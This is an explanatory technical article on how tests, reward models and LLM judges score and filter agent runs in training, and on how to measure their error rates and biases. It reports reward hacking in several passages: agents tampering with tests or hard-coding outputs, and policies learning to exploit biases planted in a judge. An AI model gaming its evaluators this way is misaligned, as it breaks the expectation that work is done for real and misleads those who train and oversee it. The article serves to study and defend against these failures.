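# Verifiers and LLM judges as training signals and as filters in agent training

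## Where evaluators enter an agent training pipeline

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task over many steps using tools. A coding agent, for instance, opens files, edits them, runs commands and uses the output to choose its next step. Developers improve agents by having them attempt tasks, scoring the attempts and training the model on the outcome. The evaluator, which produces the score, can be a set of software tests, a second model trained to predict success, or a language model prompted to act as a judge. Some developers use the score only to discard failed attempts, while others use it to steer or reward the agent.

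A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, including all its actions and all the responses from the environment, which is the files, programs or websites the agent acts on. Research papers usually call a run a "trajectory" or "rollout". The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of agent environments, writes this as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, the probability of action $a_t$ given the history $h_t$ of all observations, actions and rewards so far. For an LLM agent, an action is a piece of text, such as a shell command, and changing the policy means changing the model's weights.

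In earlier fine-tuning on human preferences, an episode consisted of one prompt and one response, as *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) explains. An agent instead acts many times, and each action changes what it observes next. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the KwaiKAT team, mentions tasks of around 200 turns. A single verdict at the end of such a task has to cover all of those turns.

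### From task to trained model

The pipeline starts with tasks whose solutions a machine can check. In the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, a verifiable task has a precise description, an executable copy of a code repository, and a set of validation tests. Developers mine such tasks from past changes to real software projects, using the human programmer's fix as the reference solution and the tests that came with it as the check. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass after the fix. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass before and after the fix, so they catch damage to behaviour that already worked.

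The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the whole sequence at a large scale for Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection. An LLM agent builds each coding environment and writes its verifier, the program that checks whether the task was done. Reflection runs the verifier on the code before and after the reference change, and keeps the task only if the result changes from fail to pass and nothing else breaks. It also removes later project history that would reveal the solution. Across all domains, Reflection cut several million tasks to nearly one million.

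In the next stage, generation, a model attempts the tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its commands can't cause harm outside it. The runs may come from a stronger "teacher" model, an earlier version of the model in training, or the current policy. Reflection used an earlier version of its own model for the first training stage. An evaluator then scores the runs.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given runs token by token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. If $D$ is the set of runs that made it into the training data, training lowers the loss

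$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau \in D} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $\tau$ is a run and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. In words, it raises the probability that the policy takes the actions in those runs. The evaluator appears nowhere in the sum, and its only influence is on which runs are members of $D$. Reflection keeps this phase short and uses it mainly to teach chat formatting, the syntax of tool calls and reasoning behaviour.

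Beam's training relies mainly on reinforcement learning (RL). The policy produces new runs, the evaluator gives each a numerical reward, and the update makes actions from high-reward runs more likely. Reflection's method follows GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several runs at the same task and rates each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Over four weeks, the policy produced more than 100 million runs. On software tasks, the reward is initially based on test results, but a solution can pass tests by tampering with them or hard-coding the expected output. This is called reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Reflection therefore has a judge check the final patch (the set of code edits) of each successful run for such tricks. A flagged run gets the same reward as a failed attempt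 of equal length.

Finally, developers test the model on tasks they held out of training. Copies and near-copies of these tasks in the training data can inflate the scores. Reflection represents each text as its set of overlapping seven-character strings, and drops a training sample if the strings it shares with an evaluation item make up at least 80 per cent of their combined set. A common measure on held-out tasks is pass@1, the share solved in a single attempt. This step also uses evaluators, but developers do not use their scores to update the model's weights.

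### Tests, reward models and judges

The simplest evaluator is a test suite. *SWE-Master* (2026), which trains agents to resolve software issues, gives a run a reward of 1 if its patch passes all fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, and 0 otherwise. A patch that passes 19 of 20 tests therefore scores the same as an empty one. The steps the agent took to reach the patch don't affect the reward either, because the tests only run the final code.

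A reward model is a model trained to predict a score for a run. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, built one for coding agents. Its input is the entire run, and its output is a single special token, YES for a resolved issue or NO for an unresolved one. The score comes from the log-probabilities $l_y$ and $l_n$ that the model assigns to the two tokens:

$$r = \frac{e^{l_y}}{e^{l_y} + e^{l_n}}.$$

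If YES has probability 0.6 and NO has 0.2, the score is 0.75. Shum and colleagues collected runs from several coding models as training examples and labelled each run by whether it passed the fail-to-pass tests. The reward model learns from these test results and can then score runs that have no tests.

An LLM judge needs no such training, since a prompt tells it what to do. Often the prompt includes a rubric, a written list of criteria. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, have one agent explore the repository and write the rubric before any grading takes place. The criteria fall under four headings: whether the edits are small and local, whether the patch meets the stated requirements, whether it avoids cheating and needless disruption, and whether the code should behave properly when it runs. Each item carries a weight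 $w_i$ of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have). A judge then compares the patch with the rubric and marks each item $s_i$ as 0 or 1, without executing any code. The total is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If a rubric has one item of each weight, a patch that misses only the "important" item scores 4/6, or about 0.67. Unlike the all-or-nothing test reward, the rubric gives partial credit and shows which criterion the patch missed.

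Papers use the terms for evaluators loosely. Shum and colleagues use "reward model" and "execution-free verifier" interchangeably, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that reward models are often called "verifier models". What an evaluator does, in particular whether it executes anything or only predicts, is a safer guide than its name. Liu and colleagues also distinguish outcome reward models, which score a whole response, from process reward models, which score each step. A rubric can likewise cover the finished patch alone or the way the agent worked.

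### Filters and generation signals

The same evaluator can serve as a filter or as a generation signal. A filter acts once, after generation, and either keeps or discards each run. With a threshold of 0.7, runs that scored 0.71 and 0.99 both enter the training set and are treated the same. A generation signal is a score or critique that changes what the agent produces, which candidate the developer picks, or how strongly the model learns from an output.

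Developers use evaluators mainly in five ways, listed here roughly in order of how much pressure each puts on the evaluator. Pressure means how hard the procedure searches for whatever scores well, including things that score well only because the evaluator makes mistakes.

1. Filtering. Failed runs never reach the training set. Supervised fine-tuning on the survivors is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT).

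2. Choosing among candidates. The agent makes N runs at one task, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-N). The evaluator now has to rank runs, and each additional candidate is another chance for a bad run with an inflated score to come out on top.

3. Correcting during generation. A score or a written critique goes back to the agent while it is still working, and its next actions depend on it. This often means judging unfinished work.

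4. Weighting. Each run or step counts in the loss according to its score, so that a run with weight 0.9 pulls three times as hard as one with weight 0.3. The size of the score now matters as well as the order. (Filtering is the special case where all weights are 0 or 1.)

5. Reward. Reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards what scored well, makes new runs with the changed policy and scores those in turn. The policy keeps adapting to the evaluator, which opens the door to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

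The order is not strict, since picking the best of a thousand candidates may well put more optimization pressure on an evaluator than mild weighting does. Liu and colleagues group the uses differently, by whether the score guides a fixed model, helps build a dataset or drives reinforcement learning. Their grouping helps locate the relevant code in a pipeline, but it combines choosing and correcting, which require different things from the evaluator.

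Real pipelines use evaluators both as filters and as training signals. According to *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026), post-training for coding models commonly uses executable checks to select successful teacher runs. KAT-Coder-V2.5's developers start with the tests, then score how each run explored the repository, located the fault and verified the fix. They remove or down-weight runs that passed by a shortcut. When a run narrowly fails, they give the agent a hint about what to inspect and let it try again, then regenerate the run without the hint so that the training data contain no outside help. In the reinforcement learning stage, tests and a trained judge model both contribute to the reward.

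The distinction also appears in work that leaves the model's weights unchanged. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that store lessons from past runs in a memory and consult them later. It contrasts using verifier output as a "one-shot filter", which only decides whether a lesson gets stored, with keeping that output attached to each memory. MemGuard keeps the reward, confidence and verdict on the record, where they help determine which memories the agent sees on later tasks and which of two conflicting lessons prevails.

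### Older roots

Three of the five uses predate LLM agents. Learned rewards go back at least to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which replaced the environment's reward with people's preferences between pairs of short segments of an agent's behaviour. The standard early reference for choosing among candidates is *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled them by whether the final answer was right, and trained a model to predict that label. At test time the model ranked 100 new solutions and returned the top one. They credit 2020 work on collaborative storytelling with ranking samples earlier. *V-STaR* (2024) calls such models outcome-supervised reward models, and the name "verifier" was already used for both trained models and exact checks. Filtering took its familiar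 form in *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). A model wrote out its reasoning for many questions, was trained only on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and then started the next round.

### A verifier that only gates the data

*Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, June 2026) describes a planning system that is a nearly pure example of a filter. An LLM translates a planning problem from ordinary language into PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which specifies the objects, possible actions, starting state and goal. A classical planner searches for a plan, and a validator checks whether the plan reaches the goal. When something goes wrong, an orchestrator picks one of 21 specialised agents, most of them for repairs such as fixing syntax or adding a missing fact about the starting state, and the planner tries again. Earlier versions called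 a large commercial model for every pick, whereas this paper trains a small model to make them.

Their data come from a teacher, GPT-5-mini, which orchestrates training problems from 11 planning domains for at most ten steps each. The filtering has three passes. First, a run survives only if it ends in a valid plan, which leaves about 200 runs. Next, paraphrased specifications and renamed objects turn these into about 5,000 variants. An LLM judge then rates each variant on the coherence of its steps and the quality of the final plan, and about 2,000 clear the threshold. Splitting the runs into single decisions, and leaving out those that fixed rules can handle, gives 12,000 to 15,000 pairs of a state $s$ and the agent $a^*$ that the teacher picked. The loss for each pair is

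$$L(\theta; s, a^*) = -\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s).$$

This formula includes no verdict or judge's rating. In the paper's words, the verifier acts as a "binary data-acceptance gate, not as a loss signal". The judge rates on a scale, but the threshold turns that rating into a pass or fail too.

### Why the line is not sharp

Even an evaluator used only as a filter affects what the model learns, because it can change the mix of tasks in the training data without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent solves an easy task nine times in ten and a hard one once in ten. If it attempts each task ten times and the filter keeps only the successes, the training data will have about nine easy examples for every hard one.

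There is also a mathematical link to reinforcement learning, which Zelikman and colleagues point out. Let $R(\tau)$ be 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failure. The gradient of the expected reward, i.e., the direction in which to change the weights so that success becomes more likely, is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)].$$

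Failed runs contribute nothing, because $R$ is zero. Successful runs contribute the gradient of their log-probability, which is the same gradient that supervised fine-tuning on them would follow. So training a model on its own filtered runs approximates reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward. The match is only approximate in STaR, which takes several training steps on the same batch and decodes each answer greedily instead of sampling it. It is looser still when the runs come from a teacher, as in the planning system, because the average is then over the teacher's runs instead of the model's own. Repeating the process makes the match closer, because the model trained on filtered runs generates the next round of data.

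The planning system's validator also operates inside the repair loop, where its error reports go to the orchestrator and influence the next pick. This feedback therefore shaped the teacher's runs before the validator filtered them. The paper proposes three next steps that would use the existing validator: treating its acceptance as a reward in reinforcement learning, periodically retraining the orchestrator on newly accepted runs, and pruning a search over possible repairs.

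## Measuring an evaluator's errors before using its scores

Every use of an evaluator passes some of its mistakes on to the model, and the type of evaluator does not reliably predict those mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of evaluator errors in reinforcement learning. On a standard set of maths problems, a rule-based answer checker produced 10.4 per cent false negatives (correct answers it rejected) and no false positives (wrong answers it accepted). An LLM judge on the same set produced 16.2 per cent false negatives and 33.6 per cent false positives. The review also covers a trained reward model that rejected 39.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted only 2.0 per cent of wrong ones. The first two results fit the common view that rules are too strict and judges too lenient, but the reward model's errors show that a learned evaluator can also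 be too strict. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends on what the evaluator checks and who built it. Developers therefore have to measure the errors, ideally before training.

### Error rates

To measure an evaluator's errors, a careful person labels a set of runs good or bad, and the evaluator accepts or rejects each one. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good runs it accepts. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad runs it accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad runs it rejects, so TNR = 1 − FPR.

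Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can hide a useless evaluator. If 90 per cent of runs are good, an evaluator that accepts everything is 90 per cent accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the same warning about judges that accept most answers. A better single number is Youden's index,

$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR},$$

which is 1 for a perfect evaluator, 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with quality, and negative for one that prefers bad runs. The accept-everything evaluator has a TPR and FPR of 1, so its J is 0.

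In reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward, J is also the average gap in reward between good and bad runs, because a good run earns 1 with probability TPR and a bad run earns 1 with probability FPR. Methods like GRPO subtract the group's average reward, which leaves only this gap to learn from. This assumes that errors are random. If the policy can learn what triggers a false positive, J measured before training overstates the gap.

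### Verifiers that agents write

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, measured both rates for verifiers written by LLM agents, like those in Beam's coding environments. Each agent was given the instruction and environment a solver would get, and wrote a program that returns PASS or FAIL for any attempted solution. The researchers then ran these programs on hidden cases from 222 tasks. The 1,566 valid cases included reference and alternative solutions, and the 3,427 invalid cases included deliberate attacks on gaps in the checks.

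Across 19 models, the verifiers accepted between 21.1 and 70.2 per cent of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2 and 96.3 per cent of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra's verifiers had the highest J in the common set-up, 0.62, accepting 67.4 per cent of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6 per cent of invalid ones. Success at catching attacks did not indicate a verifier's overall quality. On tasks that check the state of the environment, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers let no attacks through but accepted only 23.0 per cent of valid solutions.

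The false rejections were also spread very unevenly across tasks. In the records of nine models, verifiers that rejected every case for their task caused 87.9 to 96.0 per cent of the false rejections. In a credit-card task, for example, the agent wrote a list of permitted tools but left out a harmless query that the task allowed, so its verifier rejected all nine valid solutions. A filter built on such verifiers would keep most good runs on some tasks and lose all of them on others, so those other tasks would disappear from the training data. An audit should therefore report error rates by task where possible.

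Running one known good solution, as Reflection's before-and-after check on Beam's tasks does, catches a verifier that rejects everything but not one that accepts only the reference solution. To catch the second kind, Yin and colleagues suggest varying something the task leaves open, such as which file the fix goes in, and checking that the solution still passes.

Published benchmarks have faulty verifiers too. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because the original verifiers were defective. In 35 of these, all from Terminal-Bench, the program that reads the test output counted skipped tests as passes. One of their screening methods was mutation testing, in which they removed or altered one check in a verifier and confirmed that the verdict changed for at least one test case.

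### Carrying out the audit

The first step is to draw a random sample of runs from the model whose runs the evaluator will score. In reinforcement learning that model is the policy, and for a filter on teacher data it is the teacher. The sample has to be drawn before filtering, because false negatives are found only among the rejected runs.

People then label the runs without seeing the evaluator's verdict. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *ANCHOR* for a system that generates training runs for desktop-computer agents, where an LLM verifier checks whether the final screen satisfies the task. Annotators judged 100 randomly chosen runs and agreed with the verifier on 87 (95 per cent confidence interval 79.0 to 92.2 per cent). However, Wei and colleagues drew the sample "after verification", so it may contain only runs that the verifier had accepted. If so, 87 per cent is the share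 of accepted runs that annotators also judged good, and the share of good runs that the verifier rejected remains unknown.

Human labels also contain errors. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 apparently successful runs from AgentRewardBench, a collection of human-labelled agent runs, and judged 8 to be failures. In one, the task was to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose an item with a mobile screenshot. The paper also found that verifiers agreed with people less on process quality than on outcome, which it attributes to process being more subjective. It is probably worth having two people label at least part of the sample, with separate labels for outcome and process.

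Each error rate is a proportion, so a standard interval for proportions applies. For a rate $\hat p$ observed on $n$ runs, Wilson's interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 \text{ for 95 per cent},$$

and it reproduces ANCHOR's figures. Suppose an audit finds 50 good and 50 bad runs, and the evaluator accepts 45 of the good ones and 15 of the bad ones. The TPR is 90 per cent with an interval of 79 to 96, and the FPR is 30 per cent with an interval of 19 to 44. A hundred labels are enough to spot a hopeless evaluator, but not to choose between two decent ones.

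The two rates also give an estimate of how many runs in a new, unlabelled batch are truly good. If the evaluator accepts a share $\hat q$ of the batch, the estimated share of good runs is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat q - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}.$$

With the rates above, an acceptance share of 60 per cent means that about 50 per cent of runs are good. If the evaluator accepts only 30 per cent, the estimate is zero, because an evaluator with a 30 per cent FPR would accept that many even if every run were bad. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through this example and find that an interval narrower than 0.1 takes about 200 labelled runs. The variance of the estimate shows why:

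$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\frac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1}\right].$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs that only the evaluator has judged, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of bad and good runs with human labels. Running the evaluator on more data shrinks only the first term. When most runs are bad, the $m_0$ term usually dominates, so extra labels on bad runs help more. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten runs of each kind to decide how to split the remaining labels. Because of the factor $1/J^2$, halving $J$ doubles the width of the interval when everything else is equal, so a weak evaluator needs many more labels.

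### When the policy or the tasks change

The correction still works if the share of good runs changes, as long as the TPR and FPR stay the same, but these rates often change too. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 models both to answer questions and to verify the answers, on 12 benchmarks of maths, knowledge and reasoning. As the answering model got stronger, verifiers caught far fewer of its wrong answers and accepted only slightly more of its correct ones. On harder problems, verifiers accepted fewer of the correct answers.

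This complicates training, which is meant to make the policy stronger. Gupta and Joshi report one case in which a verifier's TNR fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the answers came from stronger models. That verifier had no reference answer and was measured outside reinforcement learning, so the size of the drop may differ in a training run. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates, with intervals, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also allows the error rates in its model of noisy rewards to change over time.

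Fine-tuned judges can also become less accurate when they grade answers from newer models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to pick the correct one of two answers from the same model. The answers came from an older, weaker group of models, which solved 17 to 26 per cent of the maths problems in a single attempt, and a newer group, which solved 42 to 50 per cent. Judges trained on the older group's answers were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the newer group's. Judges trained on the newer answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on those answers than judges trained on the older ones. Most of these newer judges did slightly worse on the old answers, by 3.3 points at most.

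New questions were a bigger problem. Singh and colleagues compared judges' accuracy on new answers to questions from their training set with their accuracy on questions they hadn't seen. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges did worse on the unseen questions, by up to 10.2 points. The judges had 8 to 24 billion parameters and marked maths answers, and larger judges reading agent runs may behave differently. Still, an audit that reuses a judge's training tasks is likely to overstate the judge's accuracy.

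### Ranking and calibration

Many evaluators give a score instead of a verdict, and two evaluators can give the same run the highest score but score the other runs differently. In the following example of four runs of one task, A and B are good and C and D are bad.

| Run | Truth | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | good | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| C | bad | 0.2 | 0.8 |
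| D | bad | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Both evaluators rank A first, so a developer who keeps only the top run gets a good one from either. With a threshold of 0.5, evaluator 1 accepts A and B, while evaluator 2 accepts A, C and D. Evaluator 2 has a TPR of 0.5, an FPR of 1 and a J of −0.5, so a pass/fail reward based on it would be higher on average for bad runs than for good ones.

AUC, the probability that a randomly drawn good run scores above a randomly drawn bad one, captures this difference without fixing a threshold. With $n_1$ good and $n_0$ bad runs,

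$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0} \sum_{i\ \text{good}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{bad}} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] \right),$$

where $s$ is the score and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The example has four good-bad pairs: AC, AD, BC and BD. Evaluator 1 orders all four correctly, for an AUC of 1.0. Evaluator 2 gets the two pairs with A right and the two with B wrong, for an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

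Pairwise accuracy is the share of good-bad pairs in a test set that the evaluator orders correctly, and the pairs normally come from the same task. AUC usually pools runs from many tasks, which can be misleading. For example, suppose an easy task has three good runs scored 0.8 and a bad one scored 0.9, and a hard task has one good run scored 0.1 and three bad ones scored 0.2. The pooled AUC is 9/16, or 0.56, because the evaluator gives higher scores to runs on the easy task. Within each task, it orders every pair incorrectly, and the top-scored run is bad.

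Calibration concerns the size of the scores. A calibrated evaluator's runs with scores around 0.8 are good about 80 per cent of the time. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), sort the runs into bins by score and average the gap between mean score and share of good runs, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\,\overline{s}_b - g_b\,\right|,$$

where $\overline{s}_b$ is the mean score in bin $b$ and $g_b$ the share of its runs that are good. With one bin above 0.5 and one below, evaluator 1 has an ECE of 0.15 and evaluator 2 an ECE of 0.525. (Four runs are far too few for a real estimate.)

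An evaluator can rank runs perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Halving all of evaluator 1's scores would leave its AUC at 1.0, but a threshold of 0.5 would then reject all four runs. An evaluator that gave every run 0.5 would have an ECE of zero here but could not tell the runs apart. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found both effects when comparing LLM judges with workers' ratings. Fitting a rising curve from judge scores to human ratings removed the judges' average offset, but so did predicting the mean human rating every time, without using the judges' scores. A small average error is therefore not evidence that a judge's scores are informative.

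### Matching the measure to the use

| Use | What to measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | TPR and FPR at the chosen threshold | Only the side of the threshold matters |
| Choosing among candidates | How often the top-scored of N runs is good | The order of the other runs has no effect |
| Correcting during generation | TPR and FPR on unfinished runs | Rates for finished runs may not carry over to partial work |
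| Weighting | Calibration error and AUC | The score sets how hard each run pulls |
| Reward | AUC within each task, J for pass/fail rewards, calibration for graded ones | Every run in the group affects the update |

Shum and colleagues found two reward models that were almost equally good at choosing the best run, but only one supported stable reinforcement learning. The models differed by 0.095 in AUC and threefold in calibration error. Miscalibration is harmful when it distorts scores differently from run to run, but some miscalibration is harmless. For example, halving every score changes nothing if the training method subtracts the average of the group's scores and divides by their spread.

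Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, also matched their measures to the intended use when testing models that judge code without running it. They built lists of two to five programs of which exactly one passes all tests. They used top-1 accuracy on these lists to estimate how well a judge would choose among candidates, and compared its full ranking with the ranking by share of tests passed to estimate how well it would work as a reward. They argue that pairwise accuracy on standard benchmarks predicts downstream results only weakly, partly because it ignores how far apart the scores are and seldom tests near-correct answers. Their hard lists therefore contain wrong programs that pass 70 to 90 per cent of the tests, and another set uses stronger models than the judge saw in training. Both are easy to add to an audit. Even accuracy over longer lists has only a weak positive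 correlation with results in use, so a good audit score does not replace a small trial of the actual procedure.

### A critic for production sessions

*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a measured AUC can depend on the data. The paper describes a small reward model, called a critic, trained to predict whether an agent's work on a user's request succeeded in OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents. Real sessions rarely come with tests, so the substitutes included whether the project accepted the resulting change and code survival, which is the share of the agent's lines that remain in the final accepted version. Only 4 per cent of about 152,000 pieces of work had a survival label, so the critic also learned to predict 24 rubric features, such as insufficient testing, that an LLM had annotated for every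 piece of work.

A critic trained only on benchmark runs, with test results as labels, reached an AUC of 0.48 for acceptance and 0.45 for survival on production data. With test sets of 1,547 and 1,083 pieces of work, random guessing would usually score within about 0.035 of 0.5, so 0.48 is indistinguishable from chance and 0.45 is probably slightly worse. Training on production data with survival labels and rubrics raised the AUC to 0.69. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the gap to the messiness of real sessions, where goals change and signs of success come late or never.

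The AUC of 0.69 is the highest among four survival-trained versions. The others scored 0.51, 0.54 and 0.65, so a fresh test set might well give a lower figure. Even 0.69 is modest, since it means a bad piece of work outscores a good one about three times in ten.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, the benchmark-trained critic chose worse than random, even though its AUC of 0.59 seemed acceptable. When it chose among eight runs per task, the chosen run was correct 45.6 per cent of the time, against 57.9 per cent for a random choice. One possible explanation is that the AUC was pooled across tasks, as in the easy-and-hard example above. Changing the agent had a similar effect. When picking among four runs, a critic trained on survival without rubrics beat random choice by 7.0 points on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did 8.1 points worse than random on runs by Claude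 Opus 4.5. With rubrics, the best version beat random choice by 3.9 points on Sonnet's runs and 2.6 on Opus's.

### Checking code with and without running it

Measuring an evaluator's errors still matters for coding agents, even though they can be scored with tests, because tests take a lot of work to set up and are sometimes wrong. Each repository needs a working environment with the right dependencies, relevant tests and a program to read the results. Automated tools can set this up for only a limited share of repositories, and many private or old codebases have no usable tests at all. Test suites also pass some bad patches. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack that, on 28.5 per cent of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests.

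*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator that reads code without executing it. The evaluator receives the issue, a reference patch and the candidate patch, and writes two to four questions, such as whether the fix reaches the code that fails. For each question, a sub-agent searches the repository with read-only commands and returns an answer with evidence. The evaluator then turns its verdict into a score the same way Shum and colleagues' reward model does.

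Zeng and colleagues tested Dockerless on 776 runs, half good and half bad. Its AUC was 0.81 on the runs from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.76 for GPT-5.4 as a judge and 0.67 for the best earlier open-source evaluator. On a second set of issues, its AUC was 0.72. The OpenHands critic scored 0.49 and 0.52 on the same runs, so its 0.69 on production sessions does not generalize to all coding runs. Searching contributed less than the design of Dockerless might suggest, since it reached 0.78 with no questions.

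Training with Dockerless worked nearly as well as training with real tests. The researchers fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on the 4,000 runs that Dockerless scored highest out of 16,000. The model solved 60.6 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 60.0 per cent when fine-tuned on 4,000 runs collected in full environments. Reinforcement learning from the same starting model reached 62.0 per cent with Dockerless rewards and 62.4 per cent with test rewards. Such small differences on 500 tasks could easily be noise, but the gaps on two other benchmarks were also less than 1.5 points.

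The saving comes from less preparation rather than faster scoring. During reinforcement learning, an agent's run took 2,308 seconds on average, and scoring it took between 41 and 180 seconds depending on the evaluator. Dockerless was the slowest, and its scoring took 7.2 per cent of the combined run and scoring time. The OpenHands critic takes about a second, which is fast enough to use during a live session.

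Dockerless still depends partly on tests. Its training data came from 3,700 issues with test results as labels, and its AUC measures agreement with tests, so it may miss the same faults that tests miss. It also needs a reference patch, which is available for tasks mined from a project's history but not for a new user request.

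## Systematic biases of LLM judges

A judge with a systematic bias can do much more damage than one that makes mistakes at the same rate but at random. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of runs. But if a judge's mistakes mostly favour runs with long, confident final messages, a model trained on its scores learns to write them.

### Bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

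$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality of the output, $B$ is the bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. The bias depends on features of the output such as its length or tone. The noise changes from one judgment to the next, even when the judge scores the same output twice.

Averaging repeated judgments of the same run reduces noise but not bias. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1.0 point and the judge gives polished runs a bonus of 0.5. The average of $n$ independent judgments has a noise standard deviation of $1.0/\sqrt{n}$, so 16 judgments reduce it to 0.25. Each judgment of a polished run still includes the bonus, so the average remains 0.5 too high.

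Extra judgments can even make a wrong choice more likely. Suppose a plain run deserves a score of 7.0 and gets it on average, while a polished run deserves 6.7 but gets 7.2 on average. If the noise is normally distributed, the polished run wins 56 per cent of the time with one judgment per run, 71 per cent with 16 and 92 per cent with 100.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found that three LLM judges were consistent but often wrong. The judges decided whether patches from 35 coding agents had resolved issues from SWE-bench Verified. When they judged a sample again, 88 to 92 per cent of their verdicts stayed the same. Yet for the median agent, they accepted between 40 and 66 per cent of the patches that failed the tests, depending on the judge. Asking the same judge again would probably not remove most of these errors. Some of these apparent errors may be due to faulty tests, since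 a separate model that saw the maintainers' fix disputed the test result for 23 per cent of a sample of failed patches that most judges had accepted.

### How bias reaches the trained model

Suppose 20 per cent of runs end with a confident summary, and a judge accepts these runs three times as often as equally good runs without one. Runs with a confident summary then make up 43 per cent of the filtered data. If a model trained on that data produces them at the same rate, and the same judge filters its output, their share rises to 69 per cent in the second round. Repeating the process raises it to 87 per cent in the third.

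Choosing among candidates selects more directly for the feature the judge favours. If each candidate independently has a 20 per cent chance of having a confident summary, the chance that at least one does is 59 per cent with four candidates and 97 per cent with 16. If the candidates are otherwise equal and the judge always prefers a confident summary, these are also the chances that the winner has one.

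In reinforcement learning, the policy can both repeat and exaggerate a feature that the judge favours. When Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in a judge, the policy learned to exploit them in six of eight settings.

### Order of presentation

Position bias affects judges that compare responses side by side. It is the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears, and is one of the most studied judge biases, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026).

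Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on pairs of identical responses, where the right verdict is a tie. The bias score is

$$b = P(\text{prefers the target}) - P(\text{prefers the other}),$$

and here the target is the response shown first. A score of 0 means no preference and 1 means that the judge always picks the target. No judge's position bias exceeded 0.04. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B, so newer models need their own test.

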